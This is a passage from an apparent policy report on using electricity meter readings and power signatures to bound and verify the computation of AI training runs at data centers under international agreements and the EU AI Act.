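- moving 9.5 gigabytes from main memory, with no arithmetic

Kimpson and colleagues point out that studies of chip power mostly start from known workloads and cooperative conditions, whereas a verifier has to start from the power and infer the workload.

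Even the matrix circuits may perform operations that the training algorithm doesn't require. These circuits work on blocks of fixed size, so software pads narrow matrices with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding increased the matrix operations up to 64-fold when an A100 answered very few queries at a time. Larger batches need much less padding. A conversion rate fitted to model FLOP reflects how much padding the calibration workloads needed.

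*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted in 2025 that it was unclear how closely a chip's power draw follows its hardware FLOP utilization, the share of its peak rate that its operations use. Enskat and Wiesner have since compared power with a related measure, model FLOP utilization, in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. A linear fit for each type predicted power from model FLOP utilization with an average error of 3.5 to 13.7 percent.

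However, the same data show that power is a poor indicator of utilization. The table compares training with 1 and 128 texts per batch, averaged over several models and formats.

| Chip | Utilization, batch of 1 | Utilization, batch of 128 | Power, batch of 1 | Power, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.4% | 28.1% | 189 W | 307 W |
| NVIDIA L4 | 0.5% | 22.3% | 63 W | 70 W |
| AMD MI210 | 1.2% | 44.3% | 72 W | 148 W |

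Across the six chips, utilization rose by a factor of 36 to 72, but power at most doubled. On the L4, power differed by 7 watts between doing almost no useful arithmetic and running at a normal rate.

A modest error in power thus becomes a large error in operations. On the A100, the fitted line rises by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of utilization, and its average error is 11 percent. At 307 watts, an 11 percent error is 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of utilization. The verifier might then estimate utilization at anywhere from about 21 to 36 percent when the true value is 28 percent. At 189 watts, an 11 percent error corresponds to 4.6 points, more than ten times the true utilization of 0.4 percent.

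Calibration works much better if the verifier has reliable information about the workload. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size, the average error in power fell from about 10 percent to about 1 percent, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. But the operator supplies the format and batch size, and the verifier cannot confirm either from the meter readings.

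Measuring power outside the chip is a smaller obstacle. For two of the chips, Enskat and Wiesner compared the built-in sensor with a meter on the whole machine. The two readings rose together almost perfectly, and the rest of the machine added a constant amount to the meter's reading. At a site with thousands of servers, the difference would not stay constant, because the same meter also covers cooling, networking and other jobs.

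### Carrying a calibration to other machines

Both Chicago estimators were tested on the same machines used to calibrate them. A verifier would more likely calibrate on a few sample chips and apply the result to a whole cluster.

Applying one chip's calibration to another is risky even when the chips are closely related. Zand and colleagues measured power use during training on servers with either eight B200s or eight B300s, two versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. For a large vision transformer, which consists mainly of big matrix multiplications, both chips drew 92 to 93 percent of their rated power. For ResNet-50, which consists of many small calculations, the B200 drew 58 percent and the B300 46 percent.

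Combining those power figures with the training speeds gives the energy per image. The vision transformer used 0.82 joules per image on the B200 and 0.76 on the B300. ResNet-50 used 0.23 joules on the B200 but 0.60 on the B300. If applied to the B300, a conversion rate measured on the B200 would be about right for the transformer but would overstate the amount of ResNet training by a factor of 2.6. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software for the newer chip or delays in sending it instructions, but could not tell which.

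Servers with identical chips can also perform differently. Two of the B200 servers tested differed by 14 percent in inference speed on the vision transformer. Two B300 servers agreed to within about 1 percent on image models, but one took 2.1 times as long as the other to begin answering a language-model query because it used a development version of the software. The safest calibration would use the operator's own machines and software, but the verifier would still need evidence that the operator ran that software throughout the metered period.

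## How much undeclared work can a meter rule out?

Most data centers run legitimate work, and the operator can tell the verifier what it was. The ceiling from a meter reading covers everything the chips executed, whether the operator declared it or not. If an operator declares 5 × 10^25 operations at a site with a ceiling of 3 × 10^26, the verifier still cannot say how much undeclared work the site could also have done. To get a ceiling on undeclared work, the verifier has to subtract the energy used by the declared work from the meter reading.

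That energy is known only within a range. The operator can declare how many operations the chips performed, but the energy per operation depends on the data, the voltage and the other factors described earlier. The floor on computation was so low because each operation might have used a lot of energy. The same uncertainty raises the ceiling on undeclared work, because if the declared work used less energy than expected, more was left for undeclared work.

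The machine that averaged 300 watts for an hour used 1.08 million joules. If the operator declares 2 × 10^17 operations that each added 1 to 2 pJ, and the overhead was 100 to 200 watts, then the declared work used 0.2 to 0.4 million joules and the overhead used 0.36 to 0.72 million. Subtracting the lowest value of each leaves 0.52 million joules, enough for 5.2 × 10^17 undeclared operations at 1 pJ each. If the declared operations used 1.8 pJ each and the overhead was 200 watts, nothing remains. The verifier has to use 5.2 × 10^17 as the upper bound, for the same reason that only the minimum overhead may be subtracted from a meter reading.

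This reading would not raise suspicion. With the highest energy requirements and overhead, the declared work alone could have used 1.12 million joules, more than the meter recorded. Undeclared work adds to the energy used, so only a reading above 1.12 million joules would show that some had run.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work could take place without pushing the reading above that highest honest total. The total allows for declared work at its highest cost and for the highest overhead. The site must have used at least the lowest cost and the lowest overhead. The gap between these two totals is the most energy that undeclared work could use unnoticed. Dividing it by the least energy that an extra operation can add gives the limit:

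**undeclared operations ≤ (range of declared cost × declared operations + range of overhead energy) / lowest cost of an extra operation**

Here, "range" means the highest value minus the lowest. For the 300-watt machine, the limit is (0.2 + 0.36) million joules divided by 1 pJ, or 5.6 × 10^17 operations. This is slightly more than the 5.2 × 10^17 calculated from the reading, because the formula has to cover any reading up to 1.12 million joules.

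Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. If the declared operations amount to 40 percent of what the chip could complete in the metered period at its peak rate, they took at least 40 percent of that period. At most 60 percent was free. Multiplying the free time by the chip's peak rate in its fastest format gives a second limit, and the verifier uses whichever is lower. Both limits assume the declared work really ran.

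### The worst case on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues worked out the limits for a single A100 whose declared work ran in FP16. They used these figures from their measurements:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared FP16 operation | 1.10 pJ | 2.19 pJ | 1.09 pJ |
| Overhead | 59.8 W | 101.0 W | 41.2 W |
| Extra INT8 operation | 0.51 pJ | Not needed | – |

The overhead range comes from the chip's idle readings, widened by 5 percent at each end to allow for sensor error. The two declared energy figures are averages that include about the same amount of idle power, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The energy used by an extra operation is the marginal energy described earlier.

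They express undeclared work as a share of the chip's capacity, meaning the FP16 operations it could complete in the whole period at its published peak of 312 trillion per second. The declared cost range divided by the cost of an extra operation is 1.09 / 0.51, or 2.14. The overhead range of 41.2 watts could pay for 81 trillion extra operations per second, or 0.26 of capacity. The A100 runs INT8 twice as fast as FP16, so free time counts double:

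- energy limit = 2.14 × declared share of capacity + 0.26
- time limit = 2 × (1 − declared share of capacity)

| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work widens the uncertainty about energy but leaves less time for undeclared work. The limit on it is therefore highest at an intermediate amount of declared work, where it reaches 1.16 times capacity. The limit can exceed capacity because INT8 operations run faster than the FP16 operations used to measure capacity. The operator decides how much work to run and declare, so 1.16 is the only figure that holds in every case. It amounts to 1.3 × 10^18 undeclared operations in one hour.

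Ordinary training, at 20 to 60 percent utilization, falls in the least favorable part of the table, where the limit is never below 0.69.

All of this assumes the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in FP16. Otherwise, the verifier would have to allow for all the formats tested, across which the range of energy use is 17 times as wide, and the energy limit would rule out very little undeclared work.

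If the undeclared work also ran in FP16, the worst case would fall to 0.66, because each extra operation would use at least 0.76 pJ and free time would no longer fit twice as many operations. Kimpson and colleagues consider FP16 a reasonable assumption for secret training of a frontier model, because they don't regard INT8 as a practical format for the main training run. Their argument is plausible for the A100, which has no FP8 circuits, but weaker for newer chips that support FP8 training.

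The figure of 1.16 may overstate what an operator could do. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work, and one chip may not be able to achieve all three in the same period. It also uses published peak rates. At the rates the A100 reached in the tests, the worst case would be 0.91. A test by Kimpson and colleagues confirmed that undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity can go unnoticed. Their results therefore put the true worst case between 0.41 and 1.16 under the conditions they tested.

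### What each further check adds

The verifier can lower the limit by learning more about the declared work, the undeclared work or the overhead. Each row of the next table adds one condition to those above it. The last column applies each result to 10,000 A100s over 90 days, with a total FP16 capacity of 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It treats every chip as if it had its own meter and declaration.

| Condition added | Worst case, share of capacity | Undeclared operations, 10,000 A100s |
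|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Declared work re-run, clock unknown | About 1 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Clock and memory use observed | 0.34 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Undeclared work limited to tested model layers | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Overhead range narrowed | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

Only from the third row down could the verifier rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold.

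Re-running the declared work on trusted chips with the same data removes most of the uncertainty about data values. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the remaining uncertainty is 0.05 pJ per operation instead of 1.09, which lowers the worst case to 0.34. They base this assumption on the close agreement between the A100s they tested. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, their example for chips from different vendors, the worst case would be 0.54.

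The measurement applies to the operator's chips only if they ran at the same clock speed and voltage as the chips measured. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, it must still allow for the assumed 1.5-fold effect of voltage, and re-running the work lowers the worst case only from 1.16 to about 1.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to find out the clock speed. The chip could report it through a secure channel, the facility could lock it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None is ready for use, so the figure of 0.34 and the lower ones describe what a verifier could achieve with better instruments. A verifier today would be left with a limit of about one full machine.

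The largest later reduction in the worst case, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the Pythia-6.9B layer described earlier. This raises the minimum from 0.51 pJ to 2.53 pJ. The assumption can't be checked from meter readings. If the minimum were half of 2.53 pJ, the worst case would be 0.14.

Narrowing the overhead range is easier to justify. The lowest idle reading came from a chip that had not yet started any program, and a chip that has worked throughout the period cannot be in that state. Excluding such readings reduces the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the worst case from 0.071 to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70 percent of what remains. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, leaving only the sensor error, the worst case would be 0.030.

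Narrowing the overhead helps much less if the verifier does it first. With only the declared format confirmed, it lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 1.12, because most of the uncertainty is still about how much energy the declared work uses.

### From one chip to a data center

These figures come from one chip model and one computing cluster, with no test of different voltages. An operator who controls the voltage could widen the range of energy use that is plausible for the declared work, and might also reduce the energy needed for extra operations. Either change would raise the limit, so even 1.16 is not guaranteed to hold against such an operator.

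Newer chips have a larger speed gap between number formats. On NVIDIA's Rubin, the published FP4 rate is almost nine times the BF16 rate. If declared BF16 work took half of a Rubin chip's time, the chip could use the other half to run more than four times as many FP4 operations as it could run in BF16 full-time. The verifier would then depend mainly on the energy limit, but nobody has published the energy measurements needed to calculate that limit for Rubin.

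The tests also used the A100's built-in energy counter, so the overhead range leaves out power conversion and cooling. At the 30-megawatt example site, about 15 megawatts do not reach the accelerators. If the verifier can only narrow that figure to a 1.5-megawatt range, the uncertainty over 90 days is 1.2 × 10^13 joules. At 0.35 pJ per operation, that is enough energy for 3.3 × 10^25 FP8 operations on H100s, more than three times the European threshold. Any uncertainty about the declared work would add to this.

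Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to a whole facility. The operator decides how to divide declared work among thousands of chips and several formats, and each chip has its own free time. The chips also share cooling and power equipment, whose energy use is hard to assign to any one chip. The figures above for 10,000 A100s leave out these complications.

### Accounting for chip-hours

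The time limit has another weakness, which affects honest operators. It assumes declared work ran at the chip's peak rate. If an A100 trains a model all day at 42 percent utilization, the calculation still treats 58 percent of the day as available for other work.

The same problem arises in compute accounting, where the verifier compares the total use of a site's chips with the use that declared work accounts for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which verified workloads add up to the full capacity of the developer's data centers. That would leave no capacity for a prohibited training run. In practice, the operator only has to show that the unaccounted-for capacity is too small for such a run.

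Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up such an account. One starts from chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the chips are active. The verifier then estimates how many chip-hours the declared work needed:

*chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)*

This reverses a calculation that cloud providers could use to estimate a customer's computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives that calculation as peak rate × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.

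To be safe, the verifier has to assume a high utilization. If the assumed figure is below the true one, the verifier credits the declared work with more chip-hours than it used, and the operator can use the difference for undeclared work.

At the 30-megawatt site, 21,400 H100s provide 46.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose an honest operator uses all of them to train one model in BF16 at 38 percent utilization and declares the resulting 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP. The next table shows how many chip-hours this declaration leaves unexplained under different assumptions. The last column gives the amount of training that would fit into those hours at the assumed utilization.

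| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Training that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 46.2 million | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 39.0 million | 7.2 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 35.1 million | 11.1 million | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 29.3 million | 16.9 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 17.6 million | 28.7 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The operator has done nothing wrong in any row. But if the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization, 24 percent of the chip-hours are unexplained, which is enough to train a second model above the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, the verifier must assume a utilization no more than 6 percentage points above the true figure.

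The verifier can also count hardware operations, comparing a high estimate of the operations the chips executed, based on power and other measurements, with the declared model FLOP. Recomputation complicates this comparison. If the operator in the example repeated the whole forward pass, the chips executed 8.4 × 10^25 operations for 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP. A verifier who allows one hardware operation per model FLOP would find 2.1 × 10^25 operations unexplained, even with a perfect estimate of the total. Allowing for full recomputation would explain these operations, but an operator who recomputed nothing could then use the same allowance for undeclared work.

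This method suits sites that only answer queries, because that work normally involves no recomputation. For training, it also conflicts with the chip-hour method's assumption of high utilization, so Baker and colleagues advise against combining the two methods in that case.

### Recognizing declared work by its power pattern

The remaining method avoids assumptions about efficiency. The verifier counts the chip-hours in which the power draw, or another measurement, matches the expected pattern of a declared workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes recording this pattern, or signature, while an inspector reads the code that is running. After that, the inspector could rely on the measurements alone unless they changed noticeably.

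Experiments suggest that patterns in electricity use can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, including for models their software had not seen before. Their method does not measure the number of operations.

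*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is closer to the accounting problem. Its method used only recordings of declared work as a reference and flagged anything that looked different. On a test day, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about a cluster that serves many large models.

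An honest operator can also fail this test if the reference recordings are incomplete. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. With a reference recorded in about four minutes on a single day, the test flagged 29 percent of the samples of the same inference workload on other days. A real operator would have to declare far more kinds of work than the three in this experiment, and the inspectors would have to record all of them over several days.

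Even a correct match could attribute too many chip-hours to a workload. Baker and colleagues point out that someone might make the workload take fewer chip-hours without changing its signature. They recommend further research into whether this is possible and which additional measurements would reveal it.

### When an honest operator cannot balance the account

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate the best utilization achievable in practice instead of using a theoretical maximum. Results from similar workloads and clusters would give a rough figure, and a detailed model of the hardware could improve it. In the example, assuming 45 percent utilization instead of 100 percent would reduce the unexplained time from 28.7 to 7.2 million chip-hours. The risk of a lower assumption is that the operator could find a more efficient method and keep it secret. Monitoring the program's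 power signature could help, since a major change in the program would probably alter it.

The verifier could also help the operator reach the assumed utilization, but this would give the operator technical knowledge that a rival country might not want to share. Baker and colleagues think payment could make up for this, because the operator would save on electricity. They also think the gains are limited when training already reaches about 50 percent of the theoretical maximum.

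Some inefficiency has a legitimate purpose. For example, a company may process fewer queries at a time so that each customer gets a faster answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could check response times from the customer's end and allow for the lower efficiency.

The proposed cap on the ratio of hardware operations to model FLOP would solve the problem of recomputation for an account based on hardware operations, because an operator who stayed within the cap would have no shortfall from recomputation. The cap need not be high if developers use selective recomputation. With a cap of 1.1, the operator in the example could use the allowance to hide at most 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold.

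Some chips can be left out of the efficiency calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text queries and answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Such a group cannot take part in a large training run spread over many groups, however inefficiently it works. The slow connections would also rule out some permitted uses, such as processing images or video.

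An account that remains partly unexplained after all this does not prove a violation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before drawing conclusions. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those set up under arms control treaties. The verifier could then examine the relevant chips, workloads or staff more closely, and later ask for access to information that the operator would normally keep confidential. The effort involved would also give operators a reason to keep careful records. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. That would stop any violation at the site, but could be very expensive for an operator that had simply underused its chips.

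## Which verification questions can each bound answer?

An upper bound on the number of operations a site could have executed can prove that no larger run took place there. Proving that a run did happen requires a lower bound, and an energy total alone puts that bound at or near zero.

The table sorts the main verification questions by the bound each one needs. "Energy alone" here means a trustworthy meter reading plus knowledge of which chips are on site, because both are needed for a useful upper bound.

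| Question | Bound needed | Can energy alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site stay below a threshold? | Ceiling | Yes, if the ceiling is below the threshold |
| Did the site respect a cap on its total computation? | Ceiling | Yes, if the ceiling is below the cap |
| Did several sites together stay below a threshold? | Sum of ceilings | Yes, if every site has a meter |
| Could the whole of a declared run have taken place here? | Ceiling | It can refute the claim but not confirm it |
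| How much undeclared work could the site have done? | Ceiling, after subtracting declared work | Only loosely |
| Did a training run cross a threshold? | Floor on model FLOP | No |
| Is a reported total too low? | Floor on model FLOP | No |
| Did the declared run take place at all? | Floor on declared work | No |
| Was the work training or inference? | Neither | No |
| Which model did the chips train? | Neither | No |
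| Are there sites that nobody has declared? | Neither | No |

A ceiling above the threshold or cap leaves the question open.

### A small site and the European threshold

A site that averages 0.3 megawatts for 90 days uses 0.65 GWh, or 2.33 × 10^12 joules. If all its chips are H100s, each FP8 operation uses at least about 0.35 pJ, so the site can perform at most about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. This is below the European threshold of 10^25, so the site cannot have carried out a run of that size in those 90 days.

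This result has some margin for error, because the true minimum energy per operation would have to be a third below the data-sheet figure before the ceiling reached 10^25. On the A100, the lowest measured FP16 average was only 14 percent below the data-sheet figure, and the site's overhead adds further margin. The main remaining doubt is how little energy an H100 could use at a reduced voltage, which a careful verifier would want to measure.

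The result depends on which chips are present. If the site has Blackwell chips and they ran only in FP8, the upper bound is 9.7 × 10^24, which is too close to the threshold to rely on. If it has Rubin chips and they ran in FP4, the upper bound is 3.6 × 10^25, and the verifier cannot rule out that the site exceeded the threshold.

The result also holds only for a limited time, because the site's total energy use keeps growing. An H100 site drawing 0.3 megawatts uses enough energy for 10^25 FP8 operations in about 136 days. A regulator concerned with California's threshold of 10^26 could keep clearing the same site for more than three and a half years.

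### The 30-megawatt site and the Californian threshold

For the larger example site, both H100 ceilings (3.3 × 10^26 operations in BF16 and 6.6 × 10^26 in FP8) are above California's threshold of 10^26, and the floor is far below it. The meter reading is therefore not enough to determine whether the site exceeded the threshold.

Typical figures do not settle the question either, because the answer depends on the number format, which the reading does not show. At 38 percent utilization, the site would have completed 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP in BF16, which is below the Californian threshold, or 1.3 × 10^26 in FP8, which is above it.

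A chip count could show that the operator stayed below the threshold. In 90 days, 6,500 H100s can execute at most 10^26 operations in FP8, so a site with fewer chips could not have reached the threshold, however much electricity it used. But 6,500 H100s would account for only about 9 of the 30 megawatts, and inspectors would want to know what used the rest.

Proving that the site crossed the threshold would require evidence about the program it ran. Even the earlier lower bound of 3.3 × 10^25 model FLOP, which relied on tests of the declared code, would not be enough.

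### A declaration above the ceiling

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP at the 30-megawatt site during the same 90 days. A run of that size on H100s needs at least 98 GWh, even in FP8, but the site received 64.8 GWh, so the declaration cannot be correct as it stands.

If the data-sheet figure is off by as much as it was for the A100, the site could have executed at most 7.7 × 10^26 operations. At least 2.3 × 10^26 of the declared FLOP therefore happened elsewhere or not at all. Before accusing the developer of exaggeration, the verifier should rule out mistakes in its own inputs, such as overlooking an unmetered generator or assuming H100s when the site has more efficient chips.

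A smaller exaggeration can go unnoticed. A declaration of 5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the upper bound for BF16 but not for FP8, so the developer should have to state the number format along with the total. A total below the upper bound also doesn't show that the run took place, because a developer could declare a fictitious run of that size.

Economists have used energy data in a similar way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites work that compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. In both cases, the energy used is too small for the output claimed. The economic comparison is weaker because no physical law sets a minimum amount of energy per unit of GDP.

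### Capping what a site can do

An agreement could limit a site's total computation by limiting its electricity. An H100 site that uses no more than 0.98 GWh in a given period cannot execute more than 10^25 operations of any kind in that time. Inspectors would only have to read the meter and check that nobody had replaced the chips.

However, an honest operator gets much less computation than the limit allows. At the rate estimated for the example site, ordinary BF16 training yields about 9.7 × 10^23 model FLOP per GWh. An allowance of 0.98 GWh would therefore permit a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the nominal limit. The allowance would also have to shrink with each generation of chips, to 0.18 GWh for Rubin in FP4.

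An energy cap makes more sense for a site that is supposed to be shut down, because the operator loses nothing from a low allowance and any computation is a violation. The chips would have to be off rather than idle, since 21,400 idle H100s use 4.6 GWh in 90 days.

### Adding ceilings across sites

Because a developer can split one run among several sites, the verifier has to add their ceilings:

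**total operations ≤ E₁ / e₁ + E₂ / e₂ + E₃ / e₃ + …**

where each E is the energy metered at one site and each e is the best-case energy per operation on that site's own chips. The next table applies this to three small sites over 90 days.

| Site | Average power | Best-case energy per operation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, FP8 | 0.30 MW | 0.35 pJ | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| A100s, INT8 | 0.10 MW | 0.64 pJ | 1.2 × 10^24 |
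| Blackwell chips, FP4 | 0.05 MW | 0.12 pJ | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 0.45 MW | – | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The Blackwell site uses half as much electricity as the A100 site but adds almost three times as many operations to the total, so a verifier has to convert each site's energy to operations before adding the sites together. A verifier who added the energy first and treated all the chips as H100s would get 9.9 × 10^24 operations and wrongly clear the developer.

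If a site also has a reliable chip count, the verifier can use the lower of its energy and capacity ceilings when summing across sites. The total is still loose because the errors in the ceilings are all upwards, so adding more sites does not make it more accurate. Errors in estimates can partly cancel across sites, because some estimates are too high and others too low.

Electricity use is harder to attribute when developers rent hardware, as many do, because one site meter at a cloud company covers many customers. Counting the whole site's electricity against one developer would give a very high upper bound, while isolating that developer's share requires either metering its servers separately or relying on the cloud company to report each customer's use. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, none of which would see all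 of it.

The number of sites the sum has to include depends on how well distributed training works. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many locations with little loss of efficiency. If so, verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together match a single site of 100,000. The report argues that a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford this arrangement if it cost 30 percent more than a centralized run.

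### What the European regulator needs to prove

Erben and colleagues identify two main ways a company might evade the AI Act's rules. It might report less training computation than it used, to avoid the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP, or it might not declare a large model at all. In both cases the official total is too low. To prove this from electricity use, the regulator would need a lower bound on training computation, which an energy total does not provide.

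An upper bound would instead show that a reported total was too high, but reporting too much doesn't exempt a company. Under such a law, an upper bound is mainly useful for letting organizations with little hardware prove that they are not covered.

Because of this, the proposal by Erben and colleagues relies on comparing estimates. The company would estimate its training computation twice, from its hardware (number of chips, peak rate, time and utilization) and from the size of the model and its training data. The regulator could add a third estimate by using the energy consumption to work out how many hours the chips had run. If the company's estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, or did not fit other information it had disclosed, the regulator would treat this as evidence of non-compliance.

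At the 30-megawatt site, 64.8 GWh corresponds to 46.2 million chip-hours, or about 6.3 × 10^25 model FLOP at 38 percent utilization. Applying the tenfold test to the regulator's own estimate gives these results for different reports:

| Reported model FLOP | Energy-based estimate ÷ report | More than tenfold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 12.6 | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 | 7.0 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 2.1 | No |

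The first two reports would put the model below the European threshold, but the test flags only the first. A company that used just under 10^26 FLOP could report just under 10^25 and pass the test.

A stricter test would catch more under-reporting but would also wrongly flag more companies that report honestly. Erben and colleagues note that estimates from the hardware and model-size methods can differ by a factor of two. The energy-based estimate is even less certain, because it changes threefold between 20 and 60 percent utilization. It is therefore reasonable to presume that something is wrong when the gap is tenfold, though a smaller gap could still justify asking for an explanation.

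The more serious weakness is that the method would not detect fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The company supplies all the figures, so it could reduce its reported FLOP, chip-hours and energy by the same factor and the estimates would still agree. Readings directly from the electricity supplier would prevent the company from changing the site's energy total, but it would still decide how much of that total to attribute to each model. For direct verification, the regulator, or a third party it trusts, would need access to the hardware.

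The inequality behind the ceiling does provide one firm check on such reports. If a company documents less energy than the minimum its reported FLOP would require, at least one of the two figures is wrong. This check would be more useful for catching a company that understates its electricity use than one that understates its computation.

### Energy data under the AI Act

Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption", along with the computational resources used and the training time. Providers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request.

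These figures are not yet suitable for checking training computation. The Green Software Foundation criticizes the Act for providing no standard method of measuring energy and for disclosing the results only to authorities. Providers are also allowed to estimate their energy use, and the easiest way is to multiply chip-hours by the chips' rated power. If a provider calculates its FLOP from the same chip-hours, the two figures will agree even when the chip-hours are wrong. The comparison is informative only when the energy figure comes from a meter.

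The location of that meter is still under discussion. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) compares several measurement points within a data center and recommends adding up the servers' electricity use. At the 30-megawatt site, using that total would lower the FP8 ceiling from 6.6 × 10^26 to about 5.5 × 10^26 operations, because it excludes the building's cooling and power conversion.

The energy duty has had a slow start. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models contains an exemption for missing energy data. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violated the Act (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the "de-prioritised" items for that year's secondary legislation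 and a review of the computation threshold among the priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

Work on measurement has continued nonetheless. In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for a study of AI energy use, with responses due by May 15 (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study is intended to produce a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label. It covers training and inference, and the Commission wants data on electricity, computational resources and hardware. The study's purpose is environmental, but a verifier would need the same three kinds of data to calculate a ceiling on computation. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Spencer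 Jones, 2026) reports a parallel consultation on a rating scheme for data centers.

The Commission can now demand such information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission can require when it evaluates a model. The list includes source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, but does not mention electricity records. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the AI Office or any other regulator has used energy data to check a training total.

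### Should a high ceiling prompt questions?

A regulator could still use a high ceiling to decide which sites to investigate. Electricity readings cost less than inspections, and a site whose ceiling is far above a threshold at least has the energy for a large run. The regulator would ask the operator what the site had been doing and request supporting documents, without accusing it of anything. Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring among ten ways to find unauthorized data centers or training runs, though they expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

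But almost every AI data center would attract questions. An H100 site needs to average only 0.45 megawatts for 90 days to have an FP8 ceiling above 10^25 operations. About 320 H100s use that much power, including cooling and other overhead. With FP4, about 34 Rubin chips would be enough. Sites that only answer queries would trigger the test as easily as sites that train models. If nearly all honest sites have a high ceiling, a high ceiling is very weak evidence that a particular operator broke the rules.

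A higher trigger would cover fewer sites. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that rate in BF16 takes about 101,000 H100s, which would draw around 140 megawatts. A trigger at that level would cover only a few very large sites and would miss the 30-megawatt site, which could easily pass the European threshold.

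Raising the legal threshold would make ceilings more useful. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models could soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, a verifier could clear any H100 site that averaged less than 45 megawatts over 90 days. For Rubin chips in FP4, the limit would be about 8 megawatts.

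Comparing the electricity reading with the operator's declaration is a better trigger than comparing the upper bound on computation with a threshold. The test by Kimpson and colleagues flags a site only if its total electricity use is too high for the declared work and overhead to explain, so an honest site of any size would pass. However, their A100 results showed that a dishonest site can also pass.

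How much evidence a regulator needs before questioning an operator depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If questions lead only to a short exchange of documents, the regulator can question many operators, starting with those whose electricity use least fits their declarations. If questions lead to inspections or a shutdown, a high upper bound on computation is far too weak a reason to ask them.

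### Training, inference and the choice of model

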